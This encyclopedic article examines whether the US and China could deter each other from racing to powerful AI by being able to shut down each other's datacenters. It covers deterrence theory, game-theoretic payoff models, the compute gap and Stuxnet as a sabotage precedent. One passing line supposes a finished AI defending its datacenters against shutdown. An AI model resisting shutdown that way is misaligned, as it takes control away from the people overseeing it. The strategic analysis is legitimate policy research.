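# Mutual Shutdown Capabilities over Rival States' AI Datacenters

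## Rival states able to shut down each other's AI datacenters

Two rival states have a mutual shutdown capability when each could stop the other's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) computing. Nearly all writing on the subject is about the United States and China. Supporters hope the capability would encourage restraint, because a government that expects its rival to halt a threatening AI project has less reason to start one. They fear that a state with far more capable AI than any other might use it to dominate its rivals, and that a state rushing to develop AI might build a system nobody can control. Analysts disagree about whether the capability already exists, whether governments could create it by agreement, and whether it would calm a crisis or start one.

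### What there is to shut down

Epoch AI, a research group that measures the growth of AI computing, defines an AI datacenter as one or more neighboring buildings that share an operator or hardware owner and run specialized AI chips. These chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's equivalent, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. "Compute" means computing power, and "frontier compute" means the large concentrations of AI chips that developers need to train and run the most capable models.

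AI chips need power, cooling and a network connection to do useful work, so a rival could stop a datacenter by cutting off any of these, without touching the chips. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Engineers pack the chips this tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, and fast network links join tens of thousands of them into what is effectively a single machine. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove so much heat from so little space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building expel it. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators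 in reserve.

When complete, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as the city of Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that it will cost $32 billion and take around two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Electricity helps explain why the discussion concerns the United States and China. Epoch AI expects American AI datacenters to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American generation and 2.5% of China's, but it would be half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

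### Training a model and running it

A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which developers produce an AI model. The chips work through billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes mistakes, the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections between its small processing units. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that a developer can store in a file, and they contain nearly everything the training run has produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first and most expensive stage, pre-training, that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, followed by lighter stages that refine the model for particular uses.

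Using a finished model is called inference, or serving. Running one copy of a model takes far less computing than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that one copy needs perhaps only a few dozen chips. But a popular model needs thousands of chips to answer all its users at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development.

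The damage from an interruption therefore depends on what the chips were doing. If they were serving customers, the service stops but can resume when the chips do. If they were training a model, the developer loses time and perhaps some recent progress, but can usually resume from a saved version. A single training run is exposed to interruption for months at most. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and calculated that runs longer than roughly nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later would have better chips and methods.

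A rival that waited to stop the final training run would also leave much of a project intact, because the developer would keep what it had learned from earlier work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and unreleased models.

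### Why chips are easier to stop than copies

Compute's physical properties make it a natural target for control. Sastry and colleagues, writing about regulation, stress that large AI installations are detectable, because they use so much land and power, and that chips are excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties once they are public.

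Detecting AI datacenters from a distance works fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognize them in commercial satellite images by the combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. But the group estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%, and most of the sites in it are American. Smaller sites escape notice, some buildings show no cooling equipment from above, and a state could put a datacenter underground or inside another industrial plant. Intelligence services presumably see more than a research group does. However, a photograph of a building does not show who is renting the chips or whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

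Weights are much harder to keep track of. Anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall them afterward. Hosting sites can take a model down, as Bengio and colleagues note, but determined users will have kept or reposted it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this irreversible spread across borders as a reason for states to cooperate. Theft could have the same result. No theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, although Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI datacenters may not withstand the most capable attackers.

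Disabling a datacenter therefore doesn't necessarily stop a model that was trained there. If a state disables the datacenter where its rival has just trained a dangerous model, it delays the successor and reduces the number of copies the rival can run. But if the rival has already moved a copy elsewhere, it can keep running that copy, which may need only a few dozen chips. Shutting down the rival's large datacenters would thus remove most of the danger from millions of AI systems working at once, but it would not stop the remaining copy from designing a catastrophic weapon if a single copy is capable of that.

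### What counts as a shutdown capability

A shutdown capability is a state's ability to stop a rival's frontier compute, whether by attack, by control of something the compute depends on, or through a switch that the two sides have agreed to install. A state needs one of these means because, unlike a domestic regulator, it cannot give orders to the owner of a chip in a rival country. The definition does not specify how long the stop lasts, and its effect depends heavily on the duration. A few hours would do little harm to a training run, but the largest site doubles in capacity every seven months, so a stop of half a year could leave a country well behind a rival that kept building.

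A developer's own emergency stop is part of a rival state's shutdown capability only if the rival can trigger it or compel someone else to. A company may be able to halt its model in an accident, and its government may be able to order the halt, but neither ability gives a rival government any power over the company's machines.

Export controls slow the growth of a rival's compute by withholding future chips, but they do not shut down the chips it already has. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment for making them, and it revised the rules a year later. A country under such controls can still start a training run with its existing chips, which a shutdown capability would let its rival prevent.

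A shutdown does not have to be permanent either. Destroying a datacenter with a missile counts as a shutdown, but it is the extreme case. A state that cuts off a datacenter's power, or withholds a permission its chips need to run, can later offer to restore it in exchange for concessions. Destroying the chips removes that option and leaves the rival with tens of billions of dollars less to lose.

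### Deterrence in plain terms

To deter someone from an act is to dissuade them by threatening consequences. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, sets out the standard vocabulary using the example of Taiwan. The United States wants China not to invade the island. An invasion is the red line, an act that a state says or implies will trigger its response. The threat is possible American military intervention and severe economic harm. China will weigh that threat only if it is credible, which requires capability, the means to carry it out, and will, the resolve to do so despite the harm to the United States.

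A state can deter another by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would not succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act itself, such as economic sanctions, so that an aggressor ends up worse off even if it succeeds. A shutdown capability works mainly by denial, since a state that races for more powerful AI loses the computing it was using to race. Threatening to cripple that state's ports in response to its AI project would be punishment. MIRI notes that strategists often regard credible denial as steadier and less escalatory than punishment, but that denial may deter too little unless it makes failure almost certain.

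In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an opening attack, usually one meant to destroy the enemy's means of retaliating. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which allows a state to wait. A state without it has a first-strike incentive, because waiting risks losing the ability to act. These terms need some adjustment for datacenters. A nuclear missile is both a weapon and a target, but a datacenter is mainly a target, so a state whose datacenters have been shut down may still be fully able to shut down its rival's. This is less true if its means of retaliation are AI systems running in those datacenters.

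Under nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two powers could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither can expect to gain from striking first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that a similar condition, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already holds between the AI superpowers. It argues that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which discourages such bids.

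In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to bomb a violator's datacenter. Hendrycks and his co-authors added the claim that deterrence could arise without a long treaty negotiation, although they also mention joint off-switches, which are agreed mechanisms that would let the parties stop specified AI computing.

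### Whether the arrangement could enforce itself

The central question is whether a mutual shutdown capability is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to restraint because of what the other can do to it, rather than because of legal penalties or trust. This matters more than usual here because no court can compel the United States or China to stop a training run, and each has strong reasons to suspect the other of cheating. With an agreed switch, as with a threatened attack, the question is whether it would still work when one party wanted to break the agreement.

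MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. In the tabletop exercises it describes, players representing two rival countries commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and development slowed but did not stop. MIRI concedes that this is weak evidence because the games were few and the players had to guess at the effects of attacks that no one has tried. It does show that a state can be able to sabotage a rival's AI projects without being able to stop them. A delay of some weeks may not deter a government that believes its survival is at stake.

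Each state also has to know about the other's shutdown capability, or it will not take it into account, and about the other's AI projects, or it cannot respond to them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only while states can see a good deal of each other's AI projects and can interfere with them. Security at those projects would then have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the model weights, but weak enough to let a rival government observe the projects and reach their controls. Nobody has shown that such a level of security exists, or that companies could maintain it.

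Finally, a state must be able to use the capability without starting a wider war. If it cannot, its rival may reasonably conclude that it never will, and the threat loses credibility. Hendrycks and colleagues order the possible measures from least to most escalatory: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacenters, and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

These requirements conflict. A missile strike would stop the datacenter it hit, and everyone would know who could do it again, but it would be an act of war. Covertly hacking the software that manages a training run carries much less risk of war. But the victim might repair the damage in days, and the attacker could not reveal the capability beforehand without helping the victim find and fix the vulnerability.

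## How mutual vulnerability restrains, and when it tempts a first strike

Strategists worked out most of the theory of mutual vulnerability in the late 1950s, as the United States and the Soviet Union each became able to destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), compared their position to an exchange of hostages. A ruler whose children lived at a rival's court had good reason not to attack that rival. Under the nuclear balance, whole populations serve as hostages without leaving home, because the other side's bombs can reach them.

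Mutual vulnerability keeps the peace only if neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Schelling observed that two gunfighters who can each kill the other are not safe, because whoever shoots first survives. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by shooting first. He concluded that weapons able to hit only cities are stabilizing, while weapons able to hit the other side's weapons are dangerous because they reward attacking first.

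Two parties can end up shooting even when neither wants to. Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), he disputed the common assumption that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. He argued that a country could retaliate only if enough of its bombers survived the attack and its leaders decided to retaliate and got the order through. The bombers then had to reach enemy territory, pass its defenses and destroy their targets. A failure at any stage would leave the country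 without a second-strike capability, however many bombers it had owned before the attack.

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a slower danger in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe, and when those states respond in kind, everyone ends up worse off. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

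AI computing meets at least the second of those conditions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so telling them apart would require prying into a state's military and economic secrets. Preparations for a shutdown are ambiguous too, because an intelligence service that has broken into a rival's datacenter to watch its AI projects may also be able to sabotage them.

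### What changes when the target is a datacenter

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas a shutdown is meant to stop a rival's AI project before it finishes, so the state threatening a shutdown has a deadline. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons today can normally still do so next month. But if it waits a month to shut down a rival's AI project, the project may have finished, and the new AI may defend its datacenters too well for a shutdown to work. Waiting can therefore be risky even when neither side's means of attack are in danger.

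Carrying out a shutdown threat is also more useful to the state that made it than carrying out a nuclear one. Retaliating after a nuclear attack restores nothing that the attack destroyed, so strategists have long worried that an enemy might doubt it would happen. Stopping a rival's AI project gives a fearful state what it wanted, which makes the threat easier to believe. But the state must also promise to leave the datacenters alone if the rival shows restraint, and that promise becomes harder to believe. A state that would benefit from switching off its rival's datacenters has some reason to do so whether or not the rival races.

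Schelling distinguished between targets held hostage to deter a state and the weapons that state would use to retaliate. If a state's cyber operations depend on AI systems in its datacenters, the datacenters are both kinds of target, and shutting them down destroys the hostage and disarms the state at the same time.

A country whose datacenters had all been shut down would still have its nuclear weapons. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work humans do, is unlikely to allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. Still, a rival might doubt that the country would start a nuclear war over lost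 computing.

### Whether each side's trigger survives

A state's trigger is whatever it needs to carry out a shutdown, such as missiles, trained people, hidden access to a network, or AI systems that can attack a network. How two states behave in a crisis depends on whether each state's trigger would still work after that state lost its frontier compute.

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose a state loses 10 points if it is shut down, 2 points if it shuts down its rival (from diplomatic damage and the risk of war), and nothing if neither acts. Each state has to guess the probability, r, that the other is about to act.

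If both triggers would survive a first strike, a state that strikes first loses 2 by acting and 10 when its rival retaliates, for a total of 12. A state that waits loses 10 only if its rival attacks, so its expected loss is 10r, where r is the probability it assigns to an attack. That is at most 10, so waiting is better whatever the value of r. Schelling and Wohlstetter wanted this kind of stability for nuclear forces.

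If each trigger depends on its owner's compute, a state that successfully acts first loses only 2, because the victim can no longer retaliate. Waiting still carries an expected loss of 10r, so acting first is better whenever r is above 0.2. A state can reach that figure without thinking its rival aggressive, if it sees a more than one-in-five chance that the rival is frightened enough to act. The rival is making the same calculation. Partly protecting the triggers would help a good deal. If each had an even chance of surviving, a state that acted first would lose 2 plus an expected 5 from retaliation, so acting first would be better only if r exceeded 0.7.

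Now suppose that only State A's trigger would survive an attack. A can shut down State B's datacenters without suffering retaliation, so it will attack if stopping B's project is worth more than the cost of 2. B, by contrast, faces retaliation if it attacks. But if B is convinced that an attack is coming, it expects to lose its compute whatever it does, and by striking first it can at least take down A's too. B might also set its trigger to fire automatically at the first warning, and a false warning could then start the exchange. A is dominant for as long as B stays calm, which is hard to call mutual deterrence.

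States can influence which of these situations they are in. Human teams and conventional missiles don't need a frontier datacenter. A state that comes to rely on AI for cyberattacks could run it at a small separate site. However, a large campaign might need thousands of copies of a model, more than such a site could run.

The nuclear powers similarly put missiles on submarines, where an enemy could not find them, and in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their cities undefended. The equivalent here would be for each state to protect its means of shutting down the other's datacenters but leave its own big datacenters exposed. If a state hardened its datacenters, it would have less to fear from retaliation.

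Each side would also have to know that the other's trigger was safe from attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology. If they fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack to prevent it, even if the rival's plan could not have worked. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state in this position may feel it has to strike first. A trigger that would survive an attack does not reduce these fears if it is kept secret.

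### When restraint pays: a worked example

A mutual shutdown capability can be judged by how much danger of a first strike it creates and by whether it discourages racing at all. A simple model with arbitrary units can show roughly how effective the capability would have to be to discourage racing.

Two states can each race for more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 5 if it succeeds and −1 if its rival stops it. The rival detects the project with probability d, and a shutdown attempt works with probability s. The chance of being stopped is therefore ds, so racing against a restrained rival is worth 5(1 − ds) − ds = 5 − 6ds. This is less than the 3 from holding back only when ds is greater than 1/3.

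If the probability of detecting a race (d) and the probability that sabotage then works (s) are both 0.5, the chance of being stopped is 0.25. Racing is worth 3.5, and restraint fails. If both are 0.8, the chance is 0.64, racing is worth 1.16, and restraint holds. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, excellent sabotage cannot make up for very poor intelligence. For example, a shutdown that always works does not deter if racing is detected only 30% of the time.

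The prize may be much larger than 5. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a government might expect such a system to settle its rivalry permanently. If the prize is 50, racing is worth 50 − 51ds, and restraint requires ds to exceed about 0.92. Detection and shutdown would each have to work about 96% of the time.

| Detection (d) | Shutdown success (s) | Chance of being stopped (ds) | Value of racing, prize 5 | Value of racing, prize 50 |
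|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 37.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 17.36 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.01 |

Restraint is worth 3 in every case, so when the prize is larger, restraint holds only in the last row. Shutdown capabilities strong enough to prevent racing for an ordinary advantage may be far too weak to prevent a bid for dominance, which is the case that most worries supporters of deterrence.

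In the model so far, a rival that can stop the project always does. But it may hesitate because its evidence is poor or it fears a war. Let w be the probability that it is willing to act. The chance of being stopped is then d times s times w. With d and s at 0.8 and the original prize of 5, w has to exceed 0.52 for restraint to be the better choice. If the racing state thinks its rival would fail to act half the time, racing is worth 3.08, slightly more than restraint. Willingness probably rises with the prize, since a rival that expects to be dominated has more reason to take risks. But with d and s at 0.8, the chance of being stopped is only 0.64 even if the rival is certain to be willing, well short of the 0.92 needed to deter racing for the larger prize.

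One remedy is to make a state lose more if it races and is stopped. With a prize of 50 and a 0.64 chance of being stopped, restraint would hold if a stopped racer lost about 23.5 instead of 1. Losing some computing time is unlikely to hurt that much compared with the prize. The threat would have to include something else, such as economic sanctions or military retaliation. That would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment and bring back the danger of war. Michael Mazarr doubts that this is the best course, and his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

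The calculation also treats a shutdown as final, but sabotage may only delay a project. Suppose a racer can start again after being stopped and loses 1 each time it is stopped. If its chance of being stopped on any attempt is q, it will be stopped on average q/(1 − q) times before it succeeds, so racing for the prize of 5 is worth 5 − q/(1 − q). At q = 0.64 this is 3.22, and restraint fails where it previously held. Restraint now requires q to exceed 2/3, twice the earlier threshold. This threshold is somewhat too strict because it ignores the time a racer loses, during which the rest of the world may catch up.

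If a restrained state expects its rival to shut it down by mistake half the time, restraint is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.16 it could get by racing with d and s at 0.8. A rival that attacks on thin evidence therefore weakens the incentive for restraint that it is trying to create. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. In the terms used here, ambiguity makes real bids harder to detect and false alarms more common. Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, because competitive pressure already leads developers to cut corners on safety and security.

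### RAND's models of the race

Two RAND papers analyze the race more formally. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or someone misusing it to make weapons.

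Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings a loss of c, so the country does better by accelerating if the gain is larger than c. If A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, the gain is 2. Two cautious countries then get 6 each and two accelerating countries get 5 each, but a country that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual caution to mutual acceleration.

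If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5, less than the 6 it would have had by staying cautious. Mutual caution is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because once its rival accelerates, a country bears the shared risk either way and gets 3 by joining the race but only 1 by staying out. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, finds the same structure in the use of nuclear weapons when both sides can safely retaliate and neither can safely strike first. It calls this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other to help. Each side therefore needs assurance that the other will cooperate.

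This model does not include sabotage as a choice, but a shutdown capability could enter it through x, because a cautious country that could disrupt an accelerating rival would have a better chance of finishing first. With c at 1, raising x from 0.25 to 0.4 cuts the gain from accelerating to 0.8, less than the shared cost, and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. Modest sabotage might therefore be enough where the first-mover advantage is modest. But the accelerating country could use sabotage too, which would lower x again.

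Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI arriving in any round with probability 1 − p. Until it arrives, each round pays interim returns from ordinary AI progress. A country earns C when both are cautious and F when it accelerates alone. If countries stick to one strategy throughout, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

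With the example's original figures and c = 1, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the per-round payoff from caution has to be only about 0.11 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to be 1 higher, a gap nine times as large. An arrangement that works while AGI seems remote could therefore break down as AGI gets close.

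Countries may also react to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if mutual caution brings better returns in the meantime than mutual racing. It is much weaker when AGI may arrive before the punishment does much harm. The strategy also requires each country to notice when the other cheats, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

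Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Under MAIM, states should rarely have to carry out their threats of sabotage, but in Root's opening model both do. One reason for the difference is that players in a one-shot game choose without seeing each other's moves, so neither can threaten to sabotage the other only if it races, and deterrence depends on that kind of conditional threat.

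Most of Root's extensions to the model worsened the rivalry. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce increased the incentive to compete, much as the larger prize does in the worked example, and so did adding preemptive strikes. Repeated play also worsened the rivalry, which is surprising because a well-known result in game theory holds that patient players can sustain cooperation if they expect to keep meeting. Abraham and colleagues point out that this result is weaker for AGI because its arrival ends the game. Root found possible grounds for cooperation in support of nonproliferation only after adding risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, including misuse and AI whose goals its developers did not intend.

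Martin and Kelly (2026) use similar tools but reach a more hopeful answer. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Much of the disagreement comes from the sizes assumed for the first-mover advantage and the shared risk. Racing is the rational choice in a model with a large advantage and a small risk, but restraint becomes possible if those sizes are reversed. Nobody has measured either quantity. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments assess them identically, and concede that real governments may not. If one government thinks the shared risk is grave and the other thinks it is slight, the less worried one will race and the other will probably follow.

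### Who loses more from a mutual shutdown

The two countries have very unequal computing capacity, though the models above mostly treat them as equals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger, an Inner Mongolia site that is among China's largest AI datacenters, has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI datacenter in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

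The national gap is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's and the lead of American developers at six to nine months. Suppose the United States has 70 units of frontier compute and China has 10. If each shut down everything the other had, the United States would lose seven times as much as China, and its 60-unit advantage would be gone until the outage ended. If each could stop only half, the United States would still have 35 units against 5, the same ratio as before. China gains in relative terms only if it can shut down a larger share of American compute than it loses of its own. That may be difficult because China has fewer large sites, so losing one could remove a large share of its compute. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger alone had taken 11% of all Ascend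 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip, by August 2026.

The answer could reverse depending on how long the shutdown lasts. After a power cut, both countries would get their machines back. If the attacks destroyed the chips, each would have to replace them, and the United States has far better access to new ones. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. A shortage of advanced memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The American advantage is 25 to 1 in new chips and 7 to 1 in existing capacity, which suggests that mutual destruction would eventually leave China further behind than it is now. The comparison is rough, since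 Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies have other sources of chips. Nvidia also depends on factories in Taiwan, which a war over datacenters might well disable.

China thus has more to gain from a long but reversible outage than from destruction. The United States, as the leader, has reason to avoid any exchange while it expects to win the race, but also to fear that China will not share this restraint as the finish approaches. In the worked example, the country that is behind would have a high w, because it expects to be dominated if it does nothing and would lose less in a mutual shutdown. The leader's w may be low, because it can hope to stay ahead without attacking.

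The same asymmetry affects which country needs deterring. If a lagging country had only a one-in-five chance of winning the prize of 5, and got nothing otherwise, racing would be worth 1 to it even with no threat of sabotage. It would prefer the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. Most of the restraint would therefore come from China's ability to shut down American compute, while the American ability would add little at first. But China gets the 3 only if the United States also holds back, so without some assurance of that, it has no reason to stop racing.

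These positions could change within a few years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two American policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent American AI computing through large US cloud providers, computing installed in the United States peaks in 2027 at seven times the amount available to Chinese firms, then falls to three to five times by 2030. If Washington enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 times in 2027 and could be between 5 and 17 times by 2030, depending on how fast China expands its chip production. Strict controls would preserve more of the American lead but give China less to lose in an exchange of shutdowns. Renting would narrow the lead but leave part of China's AI industry dependent on machines that American companies could switch off.

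## Cyber sabotage of AI training, with Stuxnet as precedent

Whether a threatened shutdown deters racing depends on how likely sabotage is to work and how long the damage lasts. No government has publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's AI training, so analysts argue from older cases, chiefly Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009. Stuxnet probably overstates how well sabotage works, because the attackers had years to prepare and Iran did not know it was under attack.

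### The attack on Natanz

Stuxnet targeted the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz, where Iran spun uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plant made low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power reactor or be enriched further for a bomb. It used thousands of centrifuges of a single model, the IR-1, linked in groups of 164 called cascades.

A *New York Times* article discussed in Schneier on Security's *More Stuxnet News* reported that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet together, and that Israel had rehearsed the attack on centrifuges nearly identical to Iran's. Neither government has officially confirmed this.

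Stuxnet took years to prepare. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) concludes that an early version was apparently active by late 2007. That version secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant. The institute did not know why the attackers left the other 12 alone, but noted that a limited attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuge motors in short episodes about four weeks apart, while disabling alarms and showing the operators recordings of normal operation.

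The attackers also needed unusually good intelligence. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that the malware targeted particular makes of motor-control equipment. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited the plant, did not know which makes Iran used. The control systems had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the malware inside, probably without realizing it.

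In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, or 11% to 12% of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak in November 2009. IR-1 centrifuges broke often even without interference, and officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach 10% a year. If Stuxnet caused all the unusual damage, it destroyed slightly more centrifuges in a few months than Iran might ordinarily lose in a year.

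Inspectors noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. The Iranian technicians replacing them seemed as puzzled as the inspectors, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from Kim Zetter's book on the case. In June, the security company VirusBlokAda identified the malware, which had by then spread far beyond Natanz. According to one account, a programming error in an update caused the spread. Albright and colleagues stress that the malware had to spread from computer to computer to have a good chance of reaching a plant with no internet connection, and that this spreading also made discovery more likely.

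### How much time Iran lost

Estimates of the delay range from nothing to about two years. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) had already disputed that the attack significantly slowed Iran's progress toward a weapon. In its view, some journalists had simply combined evidence of broken centrifuges with official remarks about technical problems at Natanz.

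Albright and his co-authors took a middle position in a February 2011 update. As Dawn reported, they judged that Stuxnet delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of Iran's limited supply of replacement centrifuges, but did not stop the program "or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Production rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, the period in which the centrifuges broke, and stayed at the higher level for months.

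Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A plant can fall well behind its planned number of centrifuges while its stock of enriched uranium keeps growing, and the stock matters more to a government worried about a bomb. Production might also have risen faster without the attack. Albright and colleagues found that the centrifuges produced far less than they were designed to, and that during 2010 Iran used more uranium gas for each unit of product, but they could not tell whether Stuxnet was responsible.

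It is not certain that Stuxnet broke the 1,000 centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist who analyzed the malware, cautions in *To kill a centrifuge* that nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers it infected, and that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. The United States Institute of Peace's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* cites an estimate that about 2,000 of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges had broken since the plant started in 2007, so roughly half the losses fell outside the episode that analysts connect with Stuxnet.

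Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet. It shut down many centrifuges, which probably limited further damage, and brought in hundreds of new ones despite sanctions on nuclear equipment, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), which draws on IAEA files. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that foreign software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges." Iran also briefly stopped all enrichment at Natanz that month without saying why. Albright and colleagues thought it might have been repairing damage or clearing the malware.

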